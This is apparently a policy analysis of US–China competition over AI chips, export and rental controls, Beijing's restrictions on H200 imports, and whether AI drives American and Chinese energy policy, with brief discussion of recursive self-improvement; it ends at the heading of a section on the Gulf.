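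Washington released the rule around the time Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, so it was evidently willing to annoy Beijing even then. But data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, more than a month after the suspensions on both sides expire. That leaves Washington time to soften the rule in return for something else.

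### What "super intelligence" means here

The announcement calls the goods "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips" because official terminology had changed, not because Washington was admitting to a race to build machines far more capable than people. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new name covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

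Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for all AI, including spam filters, so the phrase in the November announcement is not evidence that officials were pursuing superintelligence. Counts of the term in American documents will show a sudden rise in late 2026 that reflects only the order.

### Where each account goes wrong

The AI account predicted the H20 ban and the restriction on rentals, and it explains why Washington kept the B300 from China. It did not predict that Washington would drop the Diffusion Rule without a replacement, allow H20 sales again within months, or offer China a chip with nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. Its supporters can answer that officials wanted to win the AI race by spreading American technology, as Jacob Helberg claimed, but the goal of winning the race can justify a ban just as easily.

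The economic account explains those sales, but not why Washington held back Nvidia's newest chips, which earn the company its best profits and which Chinese companies would have paid well for. It also does not easily explain the November rule, which took Chinese customers away from data centres full of American chips. Washington may have been protecting American AI companies from Chinese competition, but that would still mean AI was the industry it considered worth protecting.

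Fear of the Chinese military predicted a steady refusal to sell. It can explain the indifference to Switzerland, but not the H200.

The pursuit of leverage best explains the trade truce, in which each side suspended controls on the same timetable. It explains the policy on chip rentals surprisingly badly. Washington cannot take back a chip that China has bought, but it can order a cloud company to cut off a customer overnight. A government that wanted to keep Chinese AI companies dependent should therefore have preferred renting to selling, but in 2026 the administration made the H200 easier to buy and harder to rent. The licence requirement does let officials approve selected rentals, so they could still use it to steer Chinese customers towards American cloud companies.

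No single ranking of aims fits all these decisions. Officials with different rankings probably won at different times. Most of them accepted that the newest chips should stay out of China but disagreed about how much of the rest was worth trading.

### What stricter rules would gain

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research firm's analysis from December 2026, estimates how much compute is at stake in that disagreement. It compares the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario Trump makes deals with China and channels its rentals through the big American cloud companies. In the other, Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rentals, and takes back the H200 licences. The table gives the American lead as a multiple of Chinese compute:

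| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls give the United States a bigger lead in every column, but the 2030 figures depend as much on China's factories as on American policy, and the policy may affect the factories. Huang and his allies argue that tighter controls speed up China's drive to make its own chips, and The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says this has already happened. If strict controls make Chinese production grow fast and deals would keep it slow, the American lead in 2030 is five times under either policy. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a reason to doubt that controls have so large an effect. Even on very optimistic assumptions, it projects that Huawei will produce only 2% as much AI computing power as Nvidia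 in 2027, so China may make little progress in replacing American chips even if controls make it try harder.

In 2027 the difference is between a sevenfold lead and a twelvefold one. If better methods cut training costs fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei guessed, the larger lead adds less than five months. Whether five months is worth giving up billions of dollars in sales and quarrelling with Beijing depends largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

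Rhodium calls this the heart of the debate. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls think that full self-improvement, where AI improves itself without human help, may be close and could give whoever gets there first a decisive lead. They also think it may be dangerous enough to justify slowing American work, which the United States can safely do only if China slows down too. Huang's side sees self-improvement as another step in normal progress, which would make the long-term market more important than a lead of a few months. Rhodium thinks full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be getting close.

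The evidence so far does not settle the question. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, though with substantial uncertainty. On those figures, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report, and that it was about to sell shares to the public. A company can also double its pace without gaining a permanent lead over its competitors, especially if they are using AI in the same way. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is among the sceptics.

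Rhodium expects Washington not to commit fully to either path, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because the president's advisers keep gaining and losing influence. BIS did not mention self-improvement in its explanation of the H200 rule or its announcement of the rental rule. Some officials may well believe that a lead of a few months could be decisive, but an administration acting on that belief would probably not have let Chinese companies rent America's best chips for 22 months.

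## Whether China wants chips for advanced AI or for self-reliance

In January 2026, Washington agreed to license the H200, a chip better than any made in China. Chinese AI companies, which were short of compute, could now apply to buy it, but Beijing had to decide whether to let them. A government that wanted the best AI as soon as possible would presumably have allowed the purchases.

There are two common interpretations of what Beijing wants. The first is that it wants AI in every factory, clinic and government office, running on a supply chain that foreigners cannot cut off. On this view, Beijing cares much less about having the world's most capable model than about having good models that are cheap to run. The second is that China is also racing the United States to build the most capable systems, and wants its own chips so it can stay in the race whatever Washington does next. Both interpretations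 imply that China wants a huge number of chips, but they differ on how long it would wait to buy them from domestic makers.

### What the plans ask for

Four official texts show how Beijing publicly ranks these aims. In April 2025 Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen leaders, at its first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua, the state news agency, summarised the session in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The State Council released its "AI Plus" plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), that August. In March 2026 China adopted its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, available in English from EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. In July 2026 Xi opened an AI conference in Shanghai with a speech published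 as *Full text* (2026).

| Text | General AI | Applications | Chips and self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Not mentioned | In the headline | In the headline; master high-end chips and basic software |
| AI Plus plan, August 2025 | Not mentioned | Six of 14 numbered items, and most of the text | Part of one sentence on AI chips; self-reliance not mentioned |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Two brief mentions | A whole chapter | A major theme of the plan |
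| Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Not mentioned | The main economic theme | Hardly touched on |

The AI Plus plan fits the first reading best. It calls for AI in crop breeding, farm drones, elder care, tutoring and municipal paperwork, among other uses. It aims for more than 70% of the relevant users to adopt smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet such targets with models a year or two behind the best, because a phone with a mediocre assistant counts as much as one with a brilliant assistant. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a translation of a follow-up plan for factories, also aims to spread the use of AI, with 1,000 companies to be picked as examples for the rest.

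China's five-year plan gives AI far more attention than the last one did. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He also saw similarities to Washington's AI plan in the talk of winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition".

But the planners keep chips and AI somewhat apart. They list chips first, followed by machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, and promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in all of them. They chose these technologies to cover strategic fields and weak links in supply chains. AI comes in the next section, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and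 AI* (2026) reported "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and quantum technology, but in the English text of the plan's chapter, the measures are for the list that begins with chips. AI gives the planners one more reason to want better chips, and a page later they specifically ask for high-performance AI chips.

China's planners say very little about general AI. They want researchers to explore "pathways towards general AI", in a sentence that also covers robots, agents and swarms. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, told DigiChina that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, a more modest goal than a machine with human-like intelligence. She noted that the government's annual work report for 2026 left it out, and concluded that Beijing considers general AI worth pursuing but is not staking the country's future on it. Under brain science, the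 planners also call for "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which her account omits, and they set no date for either goal.

The plans for computing capacity suggest the same thing. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, and a government in a hurry to build one would concentrate them in one place. The planners do promise to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" clusters, but they also want to make compute cheaper for small businesses and link data centres into a national network. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the network is meant to get more out of scarce chips. She told DigiChina that about 28% of Chinese computing runs in the cloud, compared with about 60% in the United States, which leaves many chips in small private data centres that use them inefficiently. Better use of chips would help any AI strategy, but spreading them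 among small businesses does much more to help businesses use AI than to help train a leading model.

### Xi's "superiority"

The best textual evidence for a race is Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 on what China would have to do to "win superiority in the field of AI", in CSET's translation of Xinhua's report. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated the same phrase as gaining "the advantage", which could mean less than overall leadership.

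Under either translation, Xi treated self-reliance as a way to get ahead in AI. He wanted China to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software, and to build AI hardware and software into a system it fully controls. It is hard to tell from his words alone whether China wants chips for advanced AI or for self-reliance, because he seems to have wanted Chinese chips partly for the sake of AI. Sinocism called the session "more bad news for Nvidia", and so far that has proved correct.

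In Shanghai the following year, Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He praised open-source software, offered training to developing countries, and said that AI must always stay under human control. He also objected to defining national security too broadly in AI, presumably referring to American export controls. He was speaking to foreign guests China wanted to join its new international AI organisation, so he would probably not have announced a race for advanced AI even if China were pursuing one.

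### Turning away the H200

Beijing discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in 2025, but that was a poor test of whether it puts self-reliance ahead of advanced AI. Washington had designed its export limits to make chips like the H20 bad at training AI models. Nvidia's H200 is much better at training.

By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible two months later and that officials in both capitals were still scrutinising them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each company's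 American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

By November some large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 or so were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Later that month Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

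The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 each, at the low end of prices for leading AI chips, that would be about 96,000 chips. The rest may have come from earlier sales or other sellers, or the estimate may be too high. But Chinese companies almost certainly wanted more chips than they got. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

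If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong could do more AI computation than all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026, even by the highest estimate Feith cites. Beijing would then have been turning away the Hong Kong chips for some reason other than having enough of its own.

China made an exception for training. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s to train models. AsiaOne put the likely total below 200,000. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models), where weaker chips do well enough.

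That exception suggests that Beijing cares about both self-reliance and having the best AI, since officials pursuing only the first would have had no reason to let the chips in, and no reason to set a limit if they were pursuing only the second. They let companies have a small number of American chips for the job that Chinese chips do worst. A company with 10,000 H200s running at 40% of their top speed would need nearly ten months to do the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to restrict model weights. These companies have other chips, so they can work faster than that, but an allowance of this size would not put any of them in the lead.

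The preference for Chinese chips in inference may not be very strict either. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Beijing lets those orders through, it will be accepting heavy dependence on an American supplier.

### How long a delay

People who think China is racing to build advanced AI can reasonably reply that a government can want the best AI and still turn down chips if it expects the supplier to cut it off later. Washington's reversals over the H20 had given Beijing reason to expect that. Each order that goes to Nvidia also deprives Huawei of a sale and of the practice that would make its next chips cheaper and better.

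By a rough estimate, waiting would set China back in AI by about eleven months. On IAPS's figures, H200 sales at the full American cap would have multiplied China's processing power in 2026 by more than 3.5. Dario Amodei guesses that training costs fall fourfold each year, and at that rate it would take about 0.9 years to make up for that much missing compute (4 to the power of 0.9 is about 3.5). The actual delay is probably shorter, because Beijing let some chips in and Chinese companies could still rent others abroad.

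An eleven-month delay matters more the sooner one expects the race to end. A government that shared Amodei's expectation of a possibly lasting lead by 2027 would have taken every H200 it could get and worried about Huawei later, while one that expected the contest to last 10 or 20 years could reasonably accept a year's delay for a secure supply. Beijing's restrictions are therefore fairly strong evidence that its leaders don't expect a decisive breakthrough soon, but much weaker evidence that they don't want to win the race.

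Import restrictions can also be a bargaining tool. Washington wanted the sales and was to collect a quarter of the revenue. Beijing may have been withholding approvals to win concessions, in which case the restrictions would be weak evidence of its plans for AI.

### Making a market for Chinese chips

Beijing's rules for domestic buyers are easier to interpret. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Beijing recently told data-centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to get half of their tools from Chinese toolmakers. Neither instruction improves Chinese AI in the short run.

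Subsidies and procurement rules also favour Chinese chips. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, told DigiChina that China's finance ministry had proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts. A Chinese server priced at 124 yuan would be treated as costing just over 99, and so would beat a foreign one at 100. Some data centres with Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power bills cut by up to half. A halved bill would let them run chips that need twice the electricity for the same work without paying more. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the five-year plan was finished, because public contracts more or less required it. It has since released a model trained on Chinese chips.

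These measures concern AI chips, so AI is clearly part of the reason for them. But China was also pushing out foreign technology in fields where AI had little to do with the decision. By 2020 the party had ordered government agencies and many state companies to replace all foreign technology within three years, according to *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Allen, 2025). In 2019 Yangtze Memory, which makes flash storage, had more than 800 people from its own staff and its suppliers' working full-time to replace American suppliers. The company was not yet under significant American controls, but it feared it would be the next target after ZTE.

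The state's own chip spending is weaker evidence of what China wants chips for, because the third national chip fund's targets include lithography and design software, which China needs for phone processors as well as AI chips. The most visible progress has been in older chips, though Bresnick also sees advances in high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which is for AI. Allen told the senators that Chinese chipmakers had turned from pursuing the most advanced processes to supplying their home market and leading the world in older chips. That shift could reflect what Beijing wants, but American controls also kept the chipmakers from buying the most advanced machines while still allowing them to buy older ones.

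The fund is also too small to be a crash programme for AI. It totals about $48 billion, while five American companies were expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026 alone. This comparison leaves out some Chinese spending, since Chinese companies also spend their own money, and several Chinese designers of AI chips, including Moore Threads and Biren, have recently raised additional money on the stock market.

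Allen argues that nothing Washington offers would persuade China to give up on self-reliance. He thinks that if the United States began selling China as many nuclear submarines as it wanted, China would buy them, copy them, and keep funding its own.

Beijing has not treated the H200 that way. It could have bought as many as Washington allowed and continued subsidising Huawei, but it kept most of them out. This is probably because a navy is a single customer and can buy abroad while still ordering from its own shipyards, whereas hundreds of Chinese companies choose their own chips, and most would choose Nvidia's. Beijing seems to agree with Jensen Huang that imports would slow China's own chip industry, though it disagrees with him about whether China should buy them.

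### Training abroad

ByteDance and Alibaba have continued to train large models on advanced American chips in foreign data centres. This is the best evidence from China's conduct that it wants chips for advanced AI, since companies would not need to do this just to add chatbots to household appliances.

Renting is also the least self-reliant way to get compute, as Washington showed in November 2026 by limiting rentals. Beijing could presumably have told ByteDance to stop renting. Instead, officials propose in the five-year plan to "explore the development of offshore computing power infrastructure". They list this under international cooperation and may mean data centres from which Chinese companies would serve foreign customers, but they evidently do not object in principle to Chinese computing abroad.

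The most likely explanation is that Beijing worries most about which chips data centres in China use. A chip installed in Malaysia doesn't compete in the domestic market that Beijing is trying to keep for Huawei, and companies can still bring the model trained on it back to China. That would also explain why Beijing allowed only small numbers of H200s into the mainland while companies kept much larger allowances outside it.

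Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is weaker evidence of a race. Distillation is a cheap way to come close to the leader, but it depends on the leader building the stronger model first. A company that wanted a good model for ordinary products would have as much reason to distill as one that hoped to build the best model in the world. The accusations are also against companies, and a state that wanted its industry to catch up would not need to order them to take such an obvious shortcut.

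China's open models suggest that it is not racing for a decisive lead. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of powerful models, so anyone, including American competitors, can download and study them, and Beijing encourages this in all its recent plans. A government that thought a few months' lead could decide the balance of power would be foolish to give away its best models. But a follower has less to lose from openness than a leader. Chorzempa noted that nothing in the five-year plan stops companies such as Alibaba from keeping future models to themselves. If Beijing began to restrict exports of the best Chinese models, as it restricts exports of battery technology, that would be much stronger evidence that it had come to see them as a strategic lead worth protecting.

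### Companies and the state

Much of the evidence that China is racing to build advanced AI concerns a few companies. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said he hopes to create artificial general intelligence. In 2024 he said that bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. In 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of chips its "most severe problem". Allen quotes both men as evidence that the controls work, and their statements do show that Chinese AI companies badly want better chips. But officials in Beijing decide which of those chips can be imported, and in 2026 they ruled against the companies.

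Kyle Chan of Brookings calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He told the Brookings podcast that China's leaders take AI very seriously and want it used everywhere, as they once did with computers and the internet. Even among the founders of Chinese AI companies, he said, few put AGI above everything else. He expects China to do best in robots and driverless vehicles, where it has the factories to make the parts and test the results. If he is right, China will still need vast numbers of chips, but many will be modest ones inside machines.

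The Chinese state, and not only ambitious founders, has a military reason to want more capable general models. Bresnick describes a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents in which DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly. The military wants AI to combine reports from many sensors and to advise commanders, partly because Chinese strategists have doubts about their own officers. However, many of the requests were for comparatively small sums and had short deadlines, and Bresnick concedes that some uses, such as recognising objects in images, don't need advanced chips.

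Bresnick argues that China wants both advanced AI and self-reliance. He says it is building up its own chip industry while its companies use American chips to stay near the front, and that Washington is wrong to think selling more chips would keep China dependent. The July exception for training and the renting abroad both fit this view well. But Bresnick wrote in June, before Beijing had approved any H200 imports, and a government that wanted both equally would surely have let in more of them by November. Beijing gave up a good deal of computing power to protect its own chipmakers when the two aims conflicted inside China, but it let companies use the best chips they could get where the aims didn't conflict, as in rented data centres abroad.

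AI drives some of China's chip policy. China's rules on H200s and its discounts for Chinese AI chips would make little sense without AI, even though their immediate purpose is to build up an industry. Much less of the policy depends on a race for advanced AI, strictly defined as the most capable general systems. Beijing would want Huawei to have customers even if it were content for Chinese models to stay a year behind.

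### What outsiders can't see

There is much less evidence about Beijing's reasons than about Washington's. When American officials change a chip rule, they publish the limits with pages of explanation, then argue about the change in the newspapers. Most of what is known about China's H200 policy comes from unnamed people who described instructions to reporters. Reuters asked two Chinese ministries about the chips in Hong Kong, and neither replied. Concern about dependence on American technology is a plausible motive, but that explanation comes largely from the reporters.

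Chinese officials may also disagree among themselves as much as American ones do. R. David Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that American controls may have helped economic nationalists in Beijing win an argument they would otherwise have lost because replacing the world's chip industry is so expensive, though "we may never know". If he is right, a change in which advisers influence Xi could quickly change the policy, and the restrictions of 2026 would be a poor guide to the future.

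China could also be deliberately leaving its most ambitious work out of its public plans. It has strong reasons to keep a military AI programme secret, and the five-year plan's few lines on general AI would help hide one. But a secret programme would still need a great many chips. China could have smuggled some in or set aside Huawei's best, and several hundred thousand more were in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing left those there even though they were the easiest to get, which makes a secret programme less likely.

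## How much of the competition over energy is about AI

The 600,000 H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would need about 0.84 gigawatts to run, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with their servers and cooling. Running all year, they would use about 7.4 terawatt-hours (TWh). China's electricity demand grew by around 460 TWh in 2025, or about 7.4 TWh every six days.

Chinese AI companies are short of chips, while American ones are increasingly short of sites with enough electricity to run them. AI could therefore explain a good deal of American energy policy, but much less of China's. Neither country's data centres run on oil, which governments have competed over for more than a century.

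### Electricity and fuels

Data centres need firm power, meaning power available at any hour, because their owners lose money whenever expensive chips sit idle. The owners therefore want plants that run day and night, or solar and wind farms backed by enough batteries or gas plants. This makes gas plants, nuclear plants, grids and turbines directly relevant to AI.

Gas turbines are especially scarce. Orders rose 70% in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an update from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Many American developers plan to build their own gas plants rather than wait for a grid connection. This makes the turbine shortage worse, because the IEA calculates that such a plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand to be reliable.

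AI has little to do with competition over oil, because data centres run on electricity and very little electricity is made from oil. Renewables and nuclear plants produced 43% of the world's electricity in 2025, coal 34% and gas 21%, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). That leaves about 2% for oil, which is mostly used to fuel transport and make plastic. The world would need almost as much oil if every AI data centre closed.

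Natural gas is harder to classify because it heats homes and supplies factories as well as power plants. Buildings accounted for almost 70% of the growth in gas demand in 2025, mainly because of cold weather. American power plants burned about 3.5% less gas that year, even though data centres were growing fast, because gas prices rose and power companies switched to coal. Gas use therefore doesn't always rise with AI's electricity use.

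Investors also seem to think that AI matters to only part of the energy business. The IEA studied share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found no sign that investors expected AI to lift energy companies in general, because AI's demand for energy is too small. But the shares of turbine makers, electrical equipment makers and some nuclear companies had become more closely tied to AI.

### Share of demand and share of growth

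Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. Its most recent detailed projections for the United States and China are in *Energy demand from AI*, from April 2025. The report projects that data centres' annual use will grow by about 240 TWh in the United States and about 175 TWh in China between 2024 and 2030. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* puts the resulting American total at 425 TWh. China's would be about 280 TWh.

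Dividing these figures by total electricity demand, including the forecasts in the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, gives these approximate shares for data centres:

| Place | Share of electricity in 2024 or 2025 | Share in 2030 | Share of growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.7% | 2.8% | 9% |
| United States | 4.5% | 9% | 50% |
| China | 1.1% | 2.3% | 6% |

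The 50% and 1.7% figures are both correct, but they support different conclusions about how much AI drives energy policy. The 1.7% is a share of total demand. Nearly all of the power system would still be needed without AI, so AI cannot be the reason why countries want secure and affordable electricity. The 50% is a share of the growth in demand, and that growth is why a country needs more plants and power lines than it already has. American demand barely grew for about 15 years, so power companies had little reason to expand. Data centres are the biggest single reason they now have to.

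A share of growth can mislead, though, because it depends on how much other demand changes. If data centres add 10 TWh in a year when all other demand falls by 5 TWh, they account for 200% of the growth. The gap between the United States and China in the table is mostly due to this effect. If America's data centres grew by only the 175 TWh that the IEA expects in China, they would still make up about 40% of American growth. China's data centres make up a small share of its growth because its factories, homes and cars are adding so much more demand.

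Data centres are also more concentrated than national figures show. Electric cars spread their demand over a whole country, whereas a group of data centres can overwhelm one region's grid. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including power plants, batteries and large users, are stuck waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. A local official may reasonably see AI as the main energy problem even though it is a minor one globally.

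AI accounts for only part of the growth in data centres' electricity demand. The IEA attributes almost half of the increase to servers with specialised chips, mostly for AI, about a fifth to ordinary servers, and the rest to cooling, networking and other equipment. If AI's share of that other equipment matches its share of the servers, it accounts for about 70% of the growth in data centres' demand. That would be about 6% of the growth in the world's electricity demand and 35% of the growth in America's. Only some of that AI is advanced AI in the strict sense, since the same chips also run systems that recommend videos and products.

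The forecasts could be wrong. The IEA's scenarios for data centres' electricity use in 2035 range from about 700 TWh, if AI proves disappointing, to more than 1,700 TWh, if it spreads faster than expected. Even the highest figure is only 4.4% of the world's electricity. Transport accounted for over 10% of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, slightly more than data centres, mostly because people bought electric cars.

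### What the American orders ask for

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. His order was mostly about high prices and dependence on hostile foreign suppliers. He also wanted energy for factories, farms and the armed forces, and more to sell to allies. The order doesn't mention AI. Its closest reference is a warning that the country's energy shortage would worsen because of the energy needed for "the next generation of technology".

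In February he set up the National Energy Dominance Council to advise on infrastructure and on removing regulations (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). This time the order mentioned AI, listing it after lower inflation, economic growth, jobs and manufacturing.

AI became more prominent in the four nuclear orders of May 2025 and was the whole point of the AI Action Plan that July:

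| Document | AI | Prices | Industry | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy emergency order | Not named | A main reason | Manufacturing, transport and farming | Energy for allies |
| Nuclear orders | A main reason, with reactors for AI sites | Hardly mentioned | Rebuilding the nuclear industry | Reactors and fuel |
| AI Action Plan | The main purpose | Briefly mentioned | Chip factories, and training for electricians | AI technology |

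One nuclear order begins by citing the global race to dominate AI, alongside energy independence and reliable power for national security. Another directs the Energy Department to find sites for AI data centres with advanced reactors, and to have the first reactor running within 30 months. That instruction would make no sense without AI. But Trump's main targets were much slower, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and four times as much nuclear capacity by 2050. Reactors that open in the 2030s would come too late for anyone who expects the AI race to be decided by 2027 or 2028. They would suit a government that wants to rebuild its nuclear industry, and the orders cite as a problem that two foreign countries supplied the designs for 87% of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017.

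The AI Action Plan draws the most direct link between electricity and the rivalry with China. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built up its grid, and that AI dominance depends on changing this. It recommends keeping existing plants open, getting more out of existing power lines and giving priority to new firm sources such as nuclear and geothermal plants. On the day the plan was released, Trump ordered faster permits for large data centres and the plants that supply them.

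The best evidence that AI itself matters to Washington is that Presidents Biden and Trump both offered federal land for AI data centres, though they disagreed about almost everything else in energy policy. Biden made the offer six days before leaving office, for very large data centres whose developers also built clean power. Trump later revoked Biden's order but kept the offer of land and dropped the preference for clean power.

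The AI companies wanted more than either president promised. Jones reported that Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027. At full output all year, that capacity would supply 438 TWh, more than the IEA expects all US data centres to use in 2030.

#### Wind farms and gas exports

The administration's opposition to wind and solar suggests that power for AI was not its main aim in energy, since that aim would have favored almost any plant that could open soon. It left solar and wind out of the definition of energy in the emergency order. In August 2025 it stopped work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that was about 80% complete, until a judge let construction resume a month later. Congress had already cut short the tax credits for wind and solar. The United States added 49 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, 10% less than the year before, according to the IEA.

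Supporters of the policy answer that a data centre can't run on solar panels at night. This is true of a data centre with no other supply, but most connect to a grid, where solar power lets gas plants burn less fuel during the day and batteries can store some of the solar power for the evening. Because gas turbines are scarce and new reactors are years away, rejecting wind and solar means having less power in the years when many AI executives expect the race to be decided.

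Expanding gas exports also conflicts with providing cheap power for AI. On the day he declared the emergency, Trump also told officials to resume approving new terminals for exporting liquefied natural gas (LNG). Exports raise demand for American gas and tend to raise its price, which makes power for data centres more expensive. The main American gas price rose 60% in 2025, though a cold winter also contributed. The conflict is milder than the one over wind farms, because American data centres are delayed mainly by shortages of turbines and grid connections, not of gas. Still, the administration treated exports as a benefit in themselves, while a government that put cheap power for AI first would at least have hesitated to expand them.

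Support for coal also began before the AI boom. In 2017 Trump's first energy secretary proposed paying coal and nuclear plants extra for keeping fuel on site, but regulators rejected the idea in January 2018. By 2025 AI had given officials a better argument for supporting coal. The government again helped coal plants stay open that year, and American coal use rose by 10%.

The orders that speed up permits for data centres and put reactors beside them are AI policy. The administration would very probably have promoted oil, gas and coal more widely anyway, though AI has made doing so easier to defend.

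### What China builds power plants for

China added nearly 500 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, about ten times as much as the United States. It also opened almost 80 gigawatts of coal plants. People who follow the AI race often cite figures like these as a Chinese advantage, and cheap, plentiful power does help Chinese AI companies, especially since their chips use more electricity for the same work. But this benefit doesn't show why China built the capacity.

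The extra 175 TWh a year that Chinese data centres may need by 2030 equals a constant supply of 20 gigawatts. The coal plants that China opened in 2025 alone could supply four times that at full power. If AI were the reason for the building programme, China would have built far more than it needed.

Other users account for nearly all the growth in demand. Industry accounted for half of it over the past five years, according to the IEA. Households are buying more appliances and running air conditioners through hotter summers, and more than half of the cars sold in China in 2025 were electric. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecast that demand would grow by 5.5% in 2026 because of stronger manufacturing and more car charging. China is likely to add about 2,600 TWh of annual demand between 2025 and 2030, roughly what the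 European Union uses now.

Chinese officials approved large numbers of coal plants between 2022 and 2024 in response to power shortages in parts of the country in 2021. The plants started opening in 2025, and the IEA says their main purposes are to meet peak demand and improve energy security. China's coal-fired output fell by about 1.5% that year even as its coal capacity grew, because many of the new plants are meant for hot evenings and dry years when other sources fall short. If the government were building these plants for AI, it would want them to run constantly.

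The solar record was partly due to a change in pricing rules. From June 2025, new solar farms had to compete in auctions instead of receiving a fixed price, so developers hurried to finish projects before then. Installations slowed in the second half of the year.

China's largest strategic reason for building so much is probably its dependence on imported oil. Electricity now meets over 27% of its final energy use, twice the share in 2005, compared with just over 20% in America. Electric cars and trains run on power from China's own coal, sunlight and wind, which a foreign navy can't block. China's use of petrol and diesel hardly changed in 2025, even though its economy had grown by 20% in four years. Beijing seeks the same kind of self-reliance in chips, but its energy policy began well before large language models.

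AI affects where China uses some of its electricity, who gets it and at what price. In early 2022 Beijing approved a plan to build data centres in China's western provinces, where land is cheap and wind and sunlight are plentiful, to serve customers in the crowded east. It also discounts electricity for data centres that use Chinese AI chips. But these measures explain very little of why China builds 500 gigawatts of renewables in a year.

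Even if China is building power plants for reasons other than AI, American officials could see them as a sign of an AI race and respond by building more of their own. Part of the competition over electricity would then be about AI, but only on the American side.

### The Gulf's power for American chips

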